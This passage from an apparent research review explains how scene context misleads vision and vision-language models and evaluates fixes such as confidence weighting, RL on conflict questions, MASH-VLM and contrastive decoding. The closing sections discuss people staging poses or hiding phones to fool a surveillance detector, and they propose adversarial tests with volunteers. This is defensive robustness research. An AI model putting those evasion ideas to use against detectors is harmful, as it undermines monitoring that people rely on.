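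final prediction = *p* × object-only prediction + (1 − *p*) × prediction with context

A small network estimates the confidence *p*, a number between 0 and 1, from the close-up. The network is trained to make the final prediction more accurate, so *p* should be high when the close-up alone is usually enough.

Suppose the close-up of a banana held at the ear gives a 90% probability of a banana and 10% of a phone, while the prediction with context gives 20% and 80%. If *p*, the weight on the close-up prediction, is 0.8, the final probability of a banana is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. If *p* is 0.3, it is 41%, and the network classifies the object as a phone. The classification changes when *p* is about 0.43.

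The method fails when the network misidentifies the object with high confidence. Suppose someone is holding a phone in a curved yellow case. The close-up gives a 90% probability of a banana, *p* is 0.9, and the prediction with context gives a 95% probability of a phone. The final probability of a phone is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 19%, because the formula gives the prediction with context a weight of only 0.1.

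A low *p* causes the opposite failure. In the experiment with pasted objects, CRTNet recognised 83.0% of the largest objects on a plain background and 66.4% in a scene that did not fit. The objects were the same in both cases, so an ideal weighting would have prevented most of that loss. DenseNet, which receives only the box around the object, lost 11 points, so some of the loss came from background inside the box. Removing the confidence weighting made CRTNet even less accurate, so the weighting helps but does not solve the problem.

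Because *p* depends only on the close-up, a misleading pose or background outside the box cannot lower it. Someone staging a scene to make the context determine the answer would also have to blur the object or partly cover it, which is easy to do with a hand.

### Training on conflicts

Developers can train vision-language models on questions in which the scene suggests the wrong answer. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 600 such questions, made in the same way as the ORIC benchmark but from different photographs.

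The training used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The model wrote eight answers to each question, with its reasoning. Each answer earned one point for a correct "yes" or "no" and another for following the required format. Training then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight earned the same reward, the scores gave no reason to prefer any of them.

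| Result on ORIC | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 79.6 | 82.8 |
| Absent objects correctly rejected | 84.7% | 89.8% |
| Present objects found | 74.6% | 75.9% |
| Answers that were "yes" | 44.9% | 43.1% |

About four fifths of the improvement came from absent objects, so the model mainly became better at correctly answering "no". A greater tendency to answer "no" cannot alone explain the improvement, because sensitivity (d′) also rose, from about 1.68 to 1.98. At the original sensitivity, a model that rejected 89.8% of the absent objects would have found only about 66% of the present ones. The model still missed about a quarter of the unexpected objects, the ones most important for a security camera to detect.

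Writing out its reasoning does not explain the gain, because the untrained model's score fell to 78.5 when the researchers asked it to reason first. It is less clear that the conflicts were essential, because Li and colleagues compared the trained model with the untrained one. A model trained on 600 ordinary questions would be a better comparison.

Training only on conflicts also carries a risk. In these 600 questions, objects that fit the scene are always absent and objects that don't fit are always present. A model could therefore score well by answering "no" to whatever fits and "yes" to whatever seems out of place, but it would then do badly on ordinary pictures. There is little sign that this happened. The score on AMBER, a broader test of objects, attributes and relations, rose from 87.5 to 90.5, and the score on HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, stayed at about 69 to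 70. Mixing in ordinary questions would still be a sensible precaution.

### Keeping appearance and movement apart

Video models have to separate what happens from where it happens. Bae and colleagues built MASH-VLM to do this by turning each video into two sets of signals. The spatial signals average the frames over time and keep the layout of the picture, while the temporal signals summarise each frame and the changes between frames.

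In an ordinary video model, these signals mix at every layer of the language model. MASH-VLM blocks direct exchange between the two sets, though the words of the question and answer can draw on both. It also gives both sets matching positions relative to the words, because language models tend to give more weight to signals that are close to the words in the sequence, and the set that comes last could otherwise get too much weight. A second set of position numbers records the signals' actual order.

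| Version of the model | Average on UNSCENE | Average on ordinary video tasks (MVBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Signals mix freely | 42.1% | 55.4% |
| Exchange blocked | 45.4% | 55.5% |
| Exchange blocked and positions balanced | 57.9% | 57.6% |

Most of the gain came from the positions, although the separation is the more obvious way to avoid mixing actions with places. Neither change lowered the score on ordinary videos.

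The model does poorly on actions in unusual places, which the average doesn't show. This is possibly because its temporal signals include a summary of each whole frame. If a frame shows two people boxing in a library, the summary includes the library too, so the place can still influence the model's answer about the action.

In *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model against its own likely mistakes. They had it write video captions without the words for the correct objects and actions or their close synonyms, so it produced the false words to which it assigned the highest probability. Training then moved the model's internal representation of the video towards the true caption and away from the false one. It did the same for individual objects and the actions that connect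 them.

Accuracy on a test of video hallucination rose from 83.7% to 86.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 51.0%. False captions from the model itself worked better than ones written by GPT-4, presumably because they matched the errors it tended to make. A separate score for describing videos hardly changed, from 32.5 to 32.7. These tests show fewer hallucinations in general, but they do not pair actions with unlikely places, so they do not show whether the model can recognise an action correctly when the scene is misleading.

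### Subtracting what the model expects

Some methods leave the model as it is and change how it chooses an answer. The best known is *contrastive decoding*, which runs the model on the real image and again on a distorted one. The answer to the distorted image should reflect mostly what the model expects, so the method subtracts it. In a common setting, this amounts to

adjusted odds = (odds with the real image)² / (odds with the distorted image)

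Suppose the wording of a question makes a model favour "yes" by 9 to 1, and the image favours "no" by 6 to 1. The model's odds of "yes" are 9/6 = 1.5, so it gives the wrong answer. The adjusted odds are 1.5² / 9 = 0.25, which favour "no" by 4 to 1.

This correction removes expectations that come from the words. The scene is part of the image, so a distortion that hides everything doubles the weight of the scene along with that of the object. Suppose the question is whether an image contains a ball. A baseball field favours "yes" by 12 to 1, and the lack of anything like a ball favours "no" by 4 to 1, so the model's odds of "yes" are 3 to 1. If the distorted image gives even odds, the correction squares the original odds to 9 to 1, and the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

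In practice, the gains seem to come from elsewhere. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) tested two such methods, VCD and SID, on questions from POPE and reported accuracy and the share of "yes" answers. Half of the questions are about present objects, so these two figures determine both error rates.

| Method | Random questions, present objects found | Random questions, absent objects reported | Adversarial questions, present objects found | Adversarial questions, absent objects reported |
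|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 2% | 85% | 23% |
| VCD | 85% | 8% | 91% | 35% |
| SID | 80% | 4% | 88% | 28% |

Both methods made the model answer "yes" more often. On the random questions, where it had said "yes" too rarely, VCD raised accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial questions, where it already said "yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. VCD is meant to reduce hallucinations, but it increased false reports on both sets of questions and did not improve d′ on either.

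Another part of the gain can come from a safeguard that removes improbable words before the model chooses. If "no" has a probability of 95% and "yes" 5%, a model that picks at random in those proportions will output "yes" one time in 20. A rule that drops any word less than a tenth as probable as the most probable one removes "yes". This raises accuracy without any subtraction, as would always choosing the most probable word.

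*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding* (2025) reports clear gains over both VCD and ordinary decoding on POPE. But the model in its experiments picks words at random and uses this safeguard, so the comparison may overstate the subtraction's effect. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that the change made by the subtraction carried no information about whether a question would produce a hallucination. In free-form answers, all of the improvement came from the safeguard. These two critiques make contrastive decoding, at least in its usual form, a poor candidate for correcting override.

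A version aimed at context would hide only the object. In the earlier example of a model that counts the pose twice, the odds of a phone are 1.6 for the clear banana and would be 1,600 if the contents of the hand were hidden. The adjusted odds are 1.6² / 1,600, which favour a banana by 625 to 1. For the blurred object, the odds of a phone are 320, and the adjusted odds still favour a phone by 64 to 1. This calculation assumes that the model's odds change exactly as the rule for combining cues predicts. To use the method, the object's location must also be known.

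Telling a model to ignore misleading information is less reliable. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL rate the meanings of words shown with photographs. Warning the model that the image might be irrelevant helped only in some cases. Deng and colleagues found that telling models to focus on the image instead of a false text made little difference.

### Zooming in and abstaining

Zooming in on the object removes most of the context, including context that would help the model. The results for pasted objects in *When Pigs Fly* give a rough estimate of when zooming in is worthwhile, if an object on a plain background is treated as a perfect close-up.

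| Size of object | Fitting scene | Unfitting scene | Object alone | Share of unfitting scenes at which zooming in pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 degrees | 81.4% | 41.2% | 56.7% | 61% |
| About 4 degrees | 87.3% | 51.1% | 76.6% | 30% |
| About 8 degrees | 87.7% | 66.4% | 83.0% | 22% |

CRTNet would do better without the scene only if more than 61% of scenes were misleading for the smallest objects in the table, or more than 22% for the largest. Misleading scenes are far rarer than that in ordinary use, so zooming in should supplement the full picture, not replace it. Vankadaru and DuTell also found that the wording of a question can still mislead a model after cropping.

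A close-up can instead serve as a check, with the system abstaining when the answer from the close-up differs from the answer based on the pose. If about 976 of 1,000 people with a hand at the ear hold phones and 24 hold bananas, a model that always relies on the pose makes 24 mistakes. If the close-up gives the right answer nine times in ten, the two answers disagree in about 120 cases, which go to a human reviewer, and only two or three bananas are still mistaken for phones.

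If people start staging the pose and its likelihood ratio falls to 10, about 91 of the 1,000 hold bananas, and the model that trusts the pose gets all of them wrong. With the check, about nine of these errors remain and 173 cases go to a person. Staging mostly adds work for the reviewers, as long as the close-up stays reliable and the reviewers do not rely on the pose themselves.

This arrangement is hypothetical. The earlier abstention experiments rewarded text models for judging their own uncertainty, not for noticing that two views of a picture conflict.

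### Unusual pictures and staged ones

None of these methods was tested against someone trying to defeat it. Singh and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and ORIC used unusual photographs; Gairola and colleagues added artificial scenes; and the video work used recordings that people had made for other reasons. No one changed the pictures in response to how much weight the model gave to context.

Training on ORIC questions mostly reduced false reports of plausible objects, so it might help against someone who strikes a suspicious pose with empty hands. It did much less to help models find real objects in unlikely places, which a system must do to catch someone who hides a phone by behaving normally. The feature split and the generated pictures are more relevant to that problem, since they improve recognition of objects that appear without the things usually found with them. But recognising skis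 without a skier is still very different from detecting a phone that someone is deliberately hiding.

Researchers could test this directly by giving volunteers phones and harmless objects and paying them for every wrong answer they get from a detector. The volunteers would see the detector's answers and could change their behaviour, while the researchers retrained it after each round. Comparing error rates after the volunteers had adapted would show whether a method still worked. The researchers would also need to try giving context less weight than best fits the latest pictures, because a lower weight gives people less reason to stage the context. Every round should include ordinary photographs from people with no reason to deceive the detector, so that a method cannot look successful just by ignoring useful context.
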